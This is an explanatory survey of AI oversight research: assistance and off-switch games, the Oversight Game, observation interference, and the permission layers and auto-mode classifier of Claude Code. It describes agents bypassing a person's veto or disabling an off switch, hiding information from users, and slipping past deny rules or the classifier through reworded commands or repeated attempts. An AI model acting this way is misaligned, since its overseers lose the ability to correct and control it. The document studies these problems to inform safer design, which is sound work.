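If an agent's reward isn't compared with the mentor's, the agent can avoid every catastrophe by being useless, so the 2025 paper measures reward. Plaut and colleagues let the mentor and the agent start from the same state and run separately for T steps, and define regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's. In "Heaven or Hell", if the mentor goes to Heaven, where the reward is 1 per step, and the agent goes to Hell, where it is 0, the regret is T − 1. The paper guarantees only that the agent does almost as well as the mentor, who need not be perfect.

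Local generalisation now applies to what happens next. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a nearby state, the probabilities of the possible next states may differ from those under the mentor's own choice by at most L times the distance. The proof has three steps, each of which turns an algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem:

1. Take any algorithm that learns from a correct answer in every step. Let it ask at random in about k of the T steps and learn only from those. Its expected number of mistakes is then at most T/k times what it would be over k steps with every answer given.
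2. Add the familiarity test. Each mistake now raises the risk of catastrophe by at most L × ε, so the total added risk is at most L × ε times the number of mistakes.
3. Use the same algorithm, unchanged, to earn reward. Its regret is at most T + 1 times the regret for avoiding catastrophe.

The third step works because the agent never sees the payoffs, so it has to do well on every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. One such function is the probability of moving into a particular set of states. An agent that does well on all of these functions visits nearly the same states as the mentor, and so earns nearly the same reward. The factor of about T arises because one mistake can reduce the reward in every later time step. Because of this factor, the total regret in the second step must fall to zero. If it stayed constant, the final regret would be proportional to T.

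The final theorem covers environments with infinitely many states, no resets and irreversible changes. If the mentor's policy belongs to a learnable class of dimension d and local generalisation holds, there is an algorithm whose regret is at most of the order of

L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + a constant)

where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. The number of questions grows with the same power of T. Because the exponent is below 1, the regret per step and the rate of asking both fall to zero. According to the authors, this may be the first proof that an agent can earn a high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown environment of this kind.

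The exponent gets very close to 1 as n grows, because the agent has to ask often enough to cover an n-dimensional space. Leaving out all constants and logarithms, the bound gives:

| Dimensions of a state | Questions in a million steps | Steps until the agent asks 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 5 | 316,000 | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

An agent that judges a dataset by ten features, such as its age, size and owner, could therefore need to ask the mentor about half of its first million decisions. The omitted constants make this worse, since the bound on questions also contains the largest distance between two states, raised to the power n. This is an upper bound, so a real agent might need fewer questions, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting from a set of recorded decisions would help a lot. They say the algorithm is not ready for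 practical use.

### When two different states look the same

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the state and can measure exactly how far it is from earlier states. In the dataset example it can do neither. Suppose the agent describes each dataset by its age, its size and the result of one log check. It meets 37 datasets that are all three years old and 40 gigabytes, and the log shows no use of any of them. A yearly audit program does use one, through a route the log misses, and the mentor knows about the audit.

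The agent asks about the first dataset, which is unused, and the mentor says to delete it. All the others have exactly the same description, so they are at distance zero from a case with a known answer. They pass the familiarity test for any threshold ε, and the agent deletes the one that the audit needs. It gains 36 and loses 50, for a total of −14. If it had asked about all 37, at 0.2 per question, the total would have been 28.6.

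Local generalisation fails here because copying "delete" in the state "in use" is certain to lose the data, even though the agent measures a distance of zero. No value of L can account for this loss, because L times zero is zero. The assumption may still hold for distances between the true states, but the agent can't compute those. If the agent also asked the mentor about a random tenth of these cases and followed the answers, it would still destroy an average of nine datasets in use before the mentor first said no.

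A trained agent can similarly fail to register something in full view. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied agents that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent can succeed by learning to run to the end, but it goes wrong when the coin is somewhere else. Letting the agent ask a supervisor for help consistently improved its performance. But the methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask did so only after the agent had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all, so these methods could not detect that it had moved.

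More practice with a mentor might teach an agent what to look out for, but the agent often won't get that practice. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built a set of test environments for agents that never interact with an expert in training and must judge during use when to hand over control.

### The Oversight Game

A mentor always answers, and always carefully. A real supervisor also has to decide when to pay attention. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, treat this as a game between an agent and a person, which extends the off-switch game about whether a robot lets a person turn it off. They start from a trained policy that nobody can change, and in each step this policy proposes an action. The agent then chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", and at the same moment the person chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The two choices determine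 what happens:

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The person keeps it, replaces it or shuts the system down |

The first theorem gives two conditions under which the person is no worse off when the agent asks less. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, meaning that a single function Φ of both players' policies changes by exactly as much as a player's own expected total reward whenever that player alone changes policy. The person's expected total reward is then Φ plus a term that depends only on the agent's policy. The second condition, the "ask-burden" assumption, is that this extra term does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing in some state, so the person gets no benefit from being asked apart from its effect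 on Φ.

Under these conditions, if switching from asking to playing in one state does not lower the agent's value, it does not lower the person's value either. The agent's value changes by the same amount as Φ, so Φ does not fall. The person's value changes by that amount plus the change in the extra term, and neither change is negative.

The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. Suppose the designers reward the agent only for the storage it frees, and the dataset has a 1/10 chance of being in use. With a reviewer who is always right, the agent's expected value is 1 if it plays and 0.9 if it asks, so it prefers to play. The person's expected value is −4.1 if the agent plays and 0.7 if it asks. The theorem's conclusion is false in this example, so at least one of its conditions does not hold.

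Giving both players the same reward is the simplest way to satisfy the conditions, but it makes the theorem trivial, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also proves the theorem for a setting where the person can intervene only by shutting the system down. That version assumes that the person values the proposed action at least as much as the agent does, so it excludes cases where the agent wants to take an action more than the person wants it taken. If the two rewards differ by a private part of at most κ per step for each player, a weaker result holds, in which the person can lose up to 4κ ÷ (1 − γ), or 400κ when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

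The second theorem assumes a shared reward with three penalties: one for each unsafe action that goes ahead, one for each time the agent asks and one for each time the person oversees. It also assumes that at least one pair of policies never lets an unsafe action through. The safe pair with the lowest expected penalties for asking and overseeing is then stable. Neither the agent nor the person can lower these penalties by changing policy alone without making the pair unsafe.

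The theorem doesn't imply that two learners will find this pair. Suppose the agent always plays and the person always trusts. If only the agent starts asking, the person still trusts, so the same action goes ahead and asking only adds a penalty. If only the person starts overseeing, the agent still plays, with the same result. Neither gains by changing alone, so this second pair is also stable, however harmful the actions and however large the penalty for them. Potential games guarantee that learning ends in a stable pair, but that pair may not be safe.

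### The two experiments

In both experiments, learning reached a safe pair. The first used a grid of 10 × 12 cells. Overman and Bayati trained a policy to cross it along dirt paths, then put lava in three places that the unchanged policy would walk through. The simulated person knew which moves would enter lava but not where the goal was, and picked a safe move at random when overseeing. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing.

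At the start of training, both players intervened in about half of the steps, so asking and overseeing often coincided and the players could learn that the combination helped. The rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the agent still reached the goal. By the end, the rate of asking and overseeing was 28.2%. That is a lot of supervision for a route with three hazards, although a better-informed person would probably have needed to step in less often.

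The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant works with tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock from 8 p.m., without saying which emails count as invitations or when the access should end. A language model turned each scenario into a small graph of about ten states, two of them risky on average. Two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters played the agent and the person, and each learned separately from the shared reward. On 30 scenarios held back for testing, the average reward rose from about −20 to 8.4. The rates of intervention after training were:

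| | Risky states | Safe states |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Person" oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

These figures show that two models can learn to coordinate without communicating, but they are weaker evidence that an agent would ask at the right moment in real work. The instructions told the agent to ask when a task was ambiguous or risky, and before training it already did so in about 85% of risky states. The description of a risky state often spelled out the gap, for instance that the user had given no end time. Agents missed many gaps in the programming and database tests described earlier, where they had to find the gaps themselves. A language model also played the person, and the experiment treated the outcome as safe whenever both players intervened in a risky state, which amounts to a catch rate of 100%.

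### When the person cannot stop an agent that does not ask

Overman and Bayati deliberately give the person no power to override an agent that acts without asking. They want to study what would make an agent ask voluntarily in settings where stepping in is impractical or impossible.

The person's attention therefore makes no difference unless the agent asks. A person who oversees every step of an agent that never asks does all the work of supervision and prevents nothing. If a well-trained agent asks in 99.4% of risky states and each task has two, about 12 tasks in 1,000 will still include a risky action that even a more careful reviewer could not have stopped. If an agent that is worse at recognising risk asks in only 60% of risky states, the number is 640 in 1,000.

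The design also gives the least protection against agents with the wrong goals, which need the most supervision. Such an agent, for example one rewarded only for freeing storage, has a reason not to ask, and the first theorem does not apply to it. Overman and Bayati intend their work for cooperative agents that people trust too readily, and present it as a complement to methods that monitor a possibly hostile agent from outside.

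The mentor in Plaut and colleagues' model is in the same position, since the mentor speaks only when asked. In the case of the 37 datasets, the mentor knew about the yearly audit the whole time, but the agent did not ask because the dataset looked exactly like one the mentor had already told it to delete.

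## Who should decide when the agent and the person know different things

In the case of the 37 datasets, the mentor knew about the yearly audit and the agent had read the access logs. Neither had all the facts, which is normal when an agent works through thousands of files for someone who knows what the files are for. Researchers use assistance games to study who should make the final decision. In these models, a person and an agent receive the same payoff, but at the start only the person knows how it depends on the outcome. The original version, in which both can see the state, is called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Since the two share a payoff, any reason for the agent to go ahead without asking must come from differences in what they know or how well they choose.

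### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a simple case. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. U may be positive or negative. The person knows its value, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the person, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
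- It can announce the action and wait. The person then either allows the action, for a payoff of U, or presses the off switch, for a payoff of 0.

A rational person allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting yields max(U, 0). A robot that decides alone has to go by the average of U under its belief, written E[U], and gets max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worse, because

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

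The person picks the better outcome separately for each value of U on the left side, while the robot makes one choice for all values on the right side. The difference between the two sides is the robot's incentive to wait, which is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Waiting for the person's answer helps only if that answer depends on U. If a random power cut took the person's place, waiting would sometimes replace U with 0, regardless of whether U was positive or negative, and a robot that chose for itself would do at least as well.

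People make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by assuming that a person errs mainly when little is at stake. The person allows an action with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to the person and a larger β means more errors. If β is 1 in the dataset example, the person approves 73% of harmless deletions and almost no harmful ones.

| Log checks so far | Agent decides alone | Agent waits for a rational person | Agent waits for a person who errs |
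|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| One clean | 0 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Two clean | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Three clean | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

With a rational person, waiting is better in every row, but after three clean checks it gains the agent only 0.09. With a person who errs, the agent does better after three clean checks by deleting the dataset without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is almost certain what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

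Designers cannot solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. In simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. An overconfident robot, by contrast, is hard to correct.

The result also assumes that asking carries no penalty. With the earlier penalty of 0.2, even a perfect reviewer was not worth asking after three clean checks. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave examine the assumptions that the game has one round, that the person is rational and that feedback carries no penalty. Minor changes to these can produce an agent that is no longer corrigible, meaning that it won't let people correct it or switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information about the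 person's wishes might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide alone.

### Private information on both sides

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and gives the agent and the person each their own incomplete observation of the state. The agent still has the same three options, the payoff is still shared, asking is free and the person reasons perfectly.

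Their main example is about deleting files. A person's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The agent obtains code to delete the files. The code is either legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. Both types are equally likely, and only the agent can tell them apart. If nobody runs the code, the payoff is 0. Otherwise it is:

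| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | -5 |
| Version 2.0 | -1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer, while legacy code on version 2.0 only fails to delete the files. The four combinations of code and computer version are equally likely, so a policy's average payoff is the total payoff from the combinations in which the code runs, divided by four.

If the agent asks every time, its request contains no information about the code. On version 1.0, approving yields −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, it yields +2 on average, so the person approves. The average payoff is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

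Now suppose the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, and these decisions are now always right. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 7/4. The −1 occurs under both policies, so the whole gain comes from the +3 that the person would have refused.

| Policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| The agent decides alone | 0.50 |
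| The agent runs modern code and asks about legacy code | 0.75 |
| The agent always asks | 1.00 |
| The agent runs legacy code and asks about modern code | 1.75 |
| Both know the version and the type of code | 2.00 |

Garber and colleagues report that when the agent and the person cannot share what they see, the only optimal policy is for the agent to run legacy code without asking and to ask about modern code. In their model, running code without asking represents any way of avoiding the person's veto, including disabling an off switch. So an agent can have a reason to avoid being stopped even if the person is perfectly rational and the agent's goals exactly match theirs.

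### When one side knows everything the other knows

Choosing who should decide is simpler when one side's observations are redundant, meaning they add no information about the state beyond what the other side has observed. If the agent's observations are redundant, some optimal policy has the agent always ask the person, and if the person's are redundant, some optimal policy has it never ask. In both cases, the better-informed side can decide without loss, even if it does not know the full state.

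To prove that always asking is optimal when the agent is redundant, suppose the agent saw an exact copy of the person's observation. The pair could then do at least as well as in the original game. The person would know everything the agent knows and could make every decision as well as the two could together, so always asking would be optimal. That policy never uses the agent's observation, so it gives the same payoff in the original game and is optimal there too.

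For example, if a reviewer has read the same access log as the agent and also knows about the yearly audit, the agent can leave every deletion to the reviewer. If the reviewer sees only a summary that the agent wrote and knows nothing else about the dataset, the agent gains nothing by asking in this model. In practice, the reviewer may still notice that the agent has reasoned badly, which the model rules out by assuming that both sides reason perfectly. There are also moral and legal reasons to leave a decision to a person, regardless of who knows more.

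In most real cases, the agent and the person each have information the other lacks, because the agent has read more and the person knows more about what they want. This is also true in the file-deletion game.

### Why an agent may ask a better-informed person less often

One might expect that an agent would ask more often if the person knew more. Garber and colleagues show that this can fail, using a variant with three equally likely versions of the operating system and two types of code:

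| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | -5 |
| Version 1.1 | -2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the person sees only the first digit of the version. If that digit is 1, approving loses on average with either type of code, so the person approves only version 2.0. The agent then does best by asking every time, and the average payoff is (3 + 3) ÷ 6 = 1.

If the person sees the full version number, the optimal policy changes. The agent runs type A without asking and asks about type B. The person refuses version 1.0 and approves the other two. The code now runs in every case except the one that loses 5, and the average payoff is (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3) ÷ 6 = 4/3.

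The value of asking every time would also have risen to 7/6, because the person could approve on version 1.1 as well. But the person's rule is right for type B and wrong for type A. With type A, the person would refuse a gain of 1 on version 1.0 and would still approve the action that loses 2 on version 1.1. The agent therefore gains by not asking about type A.

Giving the agent less information can also make it ask less. In another example, an agent offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code, which always helps a novice but helps an expert only if there are many bugs. An agent that can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs asks unless there are many, and the average payoff is 11/6. An agent that cannot tell "some" from "many" asks only when there are few. In the other two cases it goes ahead, because fixing the bugs is worthwhile on average across them, even for an expert.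 The average payoff falls to 5/3.

Better information never lowers the payoff that the best pair of policies can achieve. It makes new combinations of outcomes possible, and the agent may need to ask more or less often to achieve the best of them. How often the agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well the agent and the person work together.

### What a request tells the person

An agent that asks only in some cases gives the person information by asking. In the file-deletion game, a request means that the code is modern. In the dataset example, the information given by a request can also make a decision possible.

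Suppose the agent can see only one log check, and the person can see only a register of datasets that teams need. Like the log check, the register is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the log is clean, the agent's probability that the dataset is in use is 1/37. If the register lists no need for the dataset, the person's probability is also 1/37. That is too high for either of them to delete the dataset on their own evidence.

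If the agent asks only when the log is clean, and the person knows this, the person can infer from a request that the log is clean. If the register is also clean, the person's probability falls to 1/145, and the person approves. The average payoff is 0.376, the same as if one of them had seen both records. If the agent asked about every dataset, the requests would carry no information, the person would refuse them all, and the payoff would be 0.

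The person has to understand what a request means. Garber and colleagues also study a person who decides based only on their own observation and ignores the fact that the agent asked. They cite experiments in which people who could not agree on a strategy beforehand reasoned only one or two steps ahead. A person who ignores the fact that the agent asked can do worse with better information. In the next table, the person sees the row, the agent sees the column, and all six cells are equally likely.

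| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Row 2 | +2 | -3 |
| Row 3 | -4 | -4 |

A person who can distinguish all three rows approves only in row 1 and refuses in row 2, where the average is −1/2, so the average payoff is 1/3. A person who can distinguish only row 3 from the rest approves in rows 1 and 2, because their combined average is positive. The agent then asks in column A and drops the action in column B, so the average payoff is 1/2. The better-informed person refuses the +2 in row 2 because they don't realise that the agent could have screened out the −3. With a person who doesn't realise this, the agent does better here if that person can distinguish fewer rows.

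*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a more dangerous case. A warehouse robot plans a fast grasp of an item on a high shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, so the grasp would probably topple the stack. The operator cannot see this and thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is damaged. The grasp is worth +430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged, so the operator expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would let the robot proceed if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would not change the decision, so the robot carries out the grasp without asking.

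If the operator understood a request to mean that the robot had found a hazard, they would expect −840 from the grasp and stop it. The robot should then ask, even though it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the operator minds the risk, because 0.5 × 840 is more than 100. The rarity of hazards doesn't affect this decision. If the operator ignores what a request implies, they intervene only when they already think the probability of a hazard is above 34%.

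Tong shows that repetition can correct the operator's belief. The operator may see enough stacks topple, or may learn to respond if the robot keeps asking only when there is a hazard, although in Tong's model the operator still does not heed the first such request. The robot in the model can only go ahead or ask. A real robot should also have a simpler remedy, which is to drop a plan when it finds a broken bracket.

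### What changes when the agent can send messages

The simplest way to deal with private information is to share it. If the agent can send a message before the decision without lowering the payoff, and has at least as many different messages as possible observations, it can report everything it sees. The person then knows everything the agent has seen, so the agent can ask every time. In the file-deletion game, reporting "legacy" or "modern" with each request raises the payoff from 7/4 to 2. If the person can report the version instead, the agent can make every decision alone, also for a payoff of 2.

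A limited choice of messages can have the opposite effect on how often the agent asks. In one example by Garber and colleagues, the agent is in one of three situations, two rare (with a probability of, say, 1% each) and one common. The person sees one of four equally likely facts. Each figure below is the payoff multiplied by the probability of the agent's situation, so the average payoff is the sum of the cells where the action goes ahead, divided by four.

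| The person sees | Rare situation 1 | Rare situation 2 | Common situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | +5 | -10 | -1 |
| Fact 2 | -10 | +5 | -1 |
| Fact 3 | -10 | -10 | +1 |
| Fact 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Without messages, the best policy is for the agent to ask every time. The person approves only on fact 4, and the average payoff is 30/4 = 7.5. With two messages, the agent can use them to tell the rare situations apart and act alone in the common one. It then asks in only 2% of cases, and the average payoff is 39/4 = 9.75. With three messages, it can report every situation, so it again asks every time, and the average payoff is 41/4 = 10.25.

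The middle step is less clear-cut than the paper suggests, because an agent with two messages could earn the same 9.75 by asking every time, using one message for rare situation 1 and the other for both remaining situations. Raising the +1 in the table to 1.5 breaks the tie and makes asking only in the rare situations the single best policy.

Approval requests in real software are often a line or two long, so they are closer to the case with too few messages than to the case with enough. Adding a little more detail would improve the decisions a perfectly coordinated agent and person could make, but it would not necessarily make the agent ask more often.

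### Why a helpful agent may hide information

An agent also influences a decision through what it lets the person see. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an agent that shares the person's goals would ever hide information from them. They define an action as interfering if another action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff but gives the person strictly more informative observations.

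In their example, a person wants to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips, and asks for a list of the available versions. The agent knows which versions are compatible with the person's other software, but it can only remove entries from the list. If five versions are available and two are compatible, a person who picks at random from the full list succeeds 40% of the time. If the agent removes the three incompatible versions, the person always succeeds, even without knowing that the agent changed the list.

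Each removal counts as interference, because the full list contains more information than the shortened one. Interference can also be judged by assuming that the person knows the agent's rule. The shortened list then shows exactly which available versions are compatible, which the full list does not. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the agent's policy as a whole does not interfere in this second sense. They also prove that the agent does not need interfering actions if it has no private information, or if it can send the person unlimited free messages. They expect the problem to remain in practice, because reading messages takes time and people may misunderstand them.

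They find two other reasons for an agent to hide information:

- The agent may want to learn what the person prefers. For example, it could misrepresent two similar computers as different types, watch which one the person picks, and use the answer when it schedules later jobs.
- The person may choose better from a simpler description. Suppose someone has to choose between two command options, one of which is worth nothing and the other either 1 or 7. In a model where people err more when less is at stake, a short summary that names the better option yields 3.93 on average, while a manual that also gives its exact value yields 3.86.

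Hiding information can lead to worse decisions, because the person may know something that the agent does not, such as that a colleague's program needs one of the versions the agent removed. Emmons and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated choice among five products. The value of each product was the sum of two numbers. The person saw the first number for every product that the agent left visible, and the agent saw the second number for some of the products. When the agent had no private information, hiding any product lowered the average payoff. The more the agent knew, the more products it was worth hiding. When the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five, which leaves the person no real choice.

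In that last case, the person formally has the authority to choose, but the agent has made the decision. Emmons and colleagues conclude that not all interference is bad and suggest that systems could tell users when it happens and let them override it.

### What if the agent's goals are wrong?

In all these results, a good policy is one that maximises the shared payoff. That standard is right only if the agent is pursuing the person's goals. An agent with a mistaken payoff function would conclude by the same calculation that it should act without asking.

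Suppose that legacy code on version 2.0 destroys other files, for a loss of 20, but the agent still counts the loss as 1. It runs legacy code without asking, and the average payoff is (3 − 20 + 5) ÷ 4 = −3. If the agent always asked, a person who knew about the loss would refuse on both versions, for a payoff of 0. Always asking therefore raises the average payoff by 3 if the agent is wrong about the loss and lowers it by 0.75 if the agent is right. It is the better rule if the probability that the agent is wrong is above 20%. If the true loss were 200, that threshold would fall to about 1.5%.

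In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects to the original argument with cases in which a programmer's error in the payoff function removes the agent's incentive to follow a shutdown command, even though the agent is uncertain about what people want. He argues for systems that would follow such commands under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module.

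Garber and colleagues do not present their optimal policies as recommendations. They write that even the payoff function that best matches what the person tries to maximise may leave out some of what the person cares about, so an agent that avoids shutdown to increase the payoff may be concerning. They want designers to weigh payoff against deference separately for each use. They also leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice, and note that algorithms that fail to find the optimal policies may behave differently.

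Another approach is to make deference one of the agent's goals, so that it does not depend on a calculation about who knows more. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, splits the agent's goals into five parts and ranks them so that no gain in a lower part can make up for a loss in a higher one. Deference comes first and task performance last. He proves that this makes the agent corrigible in a single round of the partially observable game. In the file-deletion game, such an agent would presumably ask every time, and so earn 1 instead of 7/4 unless it could also report the type of code. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by Thornley in which the agent would have no preference between a run that ends early and one that continues, and so no reason to prevent a shutdown. This proposal would not require the agent to be uncertain about its goals.

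An agent that stays under control does not necessarily do good. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that corrigibility and benefit to the person are logically independent, so neither guarantees the other. For example, an agent may ask before every deletion and obey every answer, but if the reviewer approves deleting a dataset that an audit needs, the data is still lost.

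## Permissions and approval checks in software agents

A rule such as "always ask before a permanent deletion" has no effect until the software enforces it. Developers of coding agents have built detailed systems to enforce such rules. One of the best documented is in Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets a Claude model read files, run commands and use online accounts for a user.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six settings for how much the agent may do without asking. In manual mode, the program stops before most edits, commands and network requests and waits for the user's approval. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. In the loosest mode, almost everything runs immediately, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines. Auto mode is now the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans.

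### One deletion, layer by layer

Suppose a user in auto mode asks the agent to "clear out old data". The agent finds the old dataset in a shared folder outside its project, gets two clean log checks and proposes a command that deletes the dataset permanently. The command then meets these layers:

| Layer | What decides | Result for the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | Whether the command's text matches a rule that a person wrote | Nobody wrote a matching rule, so the command goes on to the next layer |
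| Automatic approval | Whether the action only reads, or edits files inside the project | The log checks pass, but the deletion does not qualify |
| Classifier | A second model's judgement of the action and of the user's consent | Block, because the files existed before the session and the user didn't name them |
| Prompt | The user | Appears only if the blocks mount up |
| Sandbox, if switched on | The operating system | Stops the command from changing files outside the project folder |

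There are three kinds of permission rule: deny, ask and allow. The program checks them in that order and applies the first that matches, so a narrow allow rule can't create an exception to a broad deny rule. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program enforces these rules, not the model. A sentence in the project's instruction file, such as "never delete shared data", affects what the model tries to do, but a deny rule blocks the action even if the model ignores that sentence.

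Deny rules are a form of action masking that depends on the wording of a command. A rule against commands that begin with "git push" doesn't match a push with an option between those two words, and a rule against the usual delete command wouldn't match a script that deletes the same files. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary. Like a shield whose model lacks a transition, it doesn't block harm that happens by a route nobody listed.

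The classifier works from written descriptions of what to block, which Anthropic's configuration guide divides into hard and soft denials. The built-in hard denial covers sending private data to outside destinations. No user request can clear it in auto mode, so the user has to switch modes or run the command personally. Soft denials cover destructive actions, and either an exception in the settings or a user message describing the exact action can clear them. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise it to overwrite a project's shared history, but explicitly telling it to do so does. In the dataset example, the user would have to name the dataset and tell the agent to delete it. An organisation that finds this too lenient can add deletion of shared data to the hard denials.

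A user can also set limits in conversation, for example "don't delete anything until I've spoken to the audit team". Anthropic says that the classifier then blocks matching actions until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent judges that the condition has been met. But the classifier rereads the conversation at every check, so the limit is lost if the program shortens a long conversation and drops that message. A deny rule avoids this problem.

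After a block, the agent learns which rule it hit and looks for a safer way to do the task, or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the program goes back to prompting the user. Approving the prompted action resumes auto mode. Two mistaken blocks in a row will therefore not interrupt the user, but the agent also gets several attempts. Suppose an agent tries three different ways to reach a result that the user never authorised, and the classifier stops each with an independent probability of 83%. The chance that at least one gets through before the program prompts the user is about 43%.

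A permission prompt shows the command and lets the user approve or refuse it. Often the user can also approve it and stop future prompts for similar commands. This saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same project, so one click can approve commands the user has not yet seen.

The sandbox limits what a command can do while it runs. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a sandboxed command can by default change files only in the project folder and cannot reach any website without approval. The operating system applies these limits to the command and every program it starts, so they hold even if an approved command does more than its name suggests. If the sandbox makes a command fail, the agent may propose running it outside the sandbox, and the command then goes through the permission checks again. Administrators can turn this option off.

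The sandbox's limits cover shell commands but not the agent's other tools. A limit on file access also does not protect data held elsewhere. The call that wiped PocketOS's database went over the network to a cloud provider. A sandbox would have stopped a shell command from making that call only if nobody had already approved the provider's address.

### What the classifier can and cannot see

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's proposed actions, except for simple lookups such as file reads. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. In the dataset example, its input includes the user's request to remove old data and the agent's proposal to delete this folder, but not the two clean log checks. It can't estimate the probability that the dataset is in use, so it decides whether the agent has the authority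 to delete the folder.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two reasons for this design. If the classifier read the agent's explanations, a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier" could lead it to a bad decision. If it read the contents of files and web pages, hostile text in them could influence it. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the results of its actions made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Withholding the user's messages as well gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

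The check has two stages. A fast filter, told to lean towards blocking, answers yes or no. If it flags an action, the same model looks again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured both on 10,000 real actions by its own staff and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
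| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The classifier was tested on only 52 cases, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to overwrite history. Anthropic says it has found no wording of the classifier's instructions that fixes this without making the classifier worse overall. It describes auto mode as an improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, and arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

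The coding tool Cursor instead uses a classifier that can open and search files in the project before it decides, as Gomes and McPeak describe in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. They reason that nobody can judge a command that runs a script without knowing what is in the script. Reading the files gives the classifier more evidence, but also exposes it to whatever they contain. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and returns an explanation to the agent. About 7% of chats include at least one interruption of the user. Gomes and McPeak don't report what share of harmful actions the classifier stops, so it isn't possible to tell from these figures which design is safer. They did test whether its decisions were consistent. If it allowed the same case six times and blocked it four times, they treated the policy as too vague and rewrote it.

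Claude Code now also gives its classifier some facts that don't pass through the agent. Before a command that might discard unsaved work, the program checks whether any exists and passes the answer to the classifier. The documentation also describes how an organisation can attach its own notes to the result of an action. A company could use this to look up each dataset in its register of needed data and give the classifier the entry. The classifier would then have evidence about the dataset that the agent could not have altered.

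### People and the classifier on the same commands

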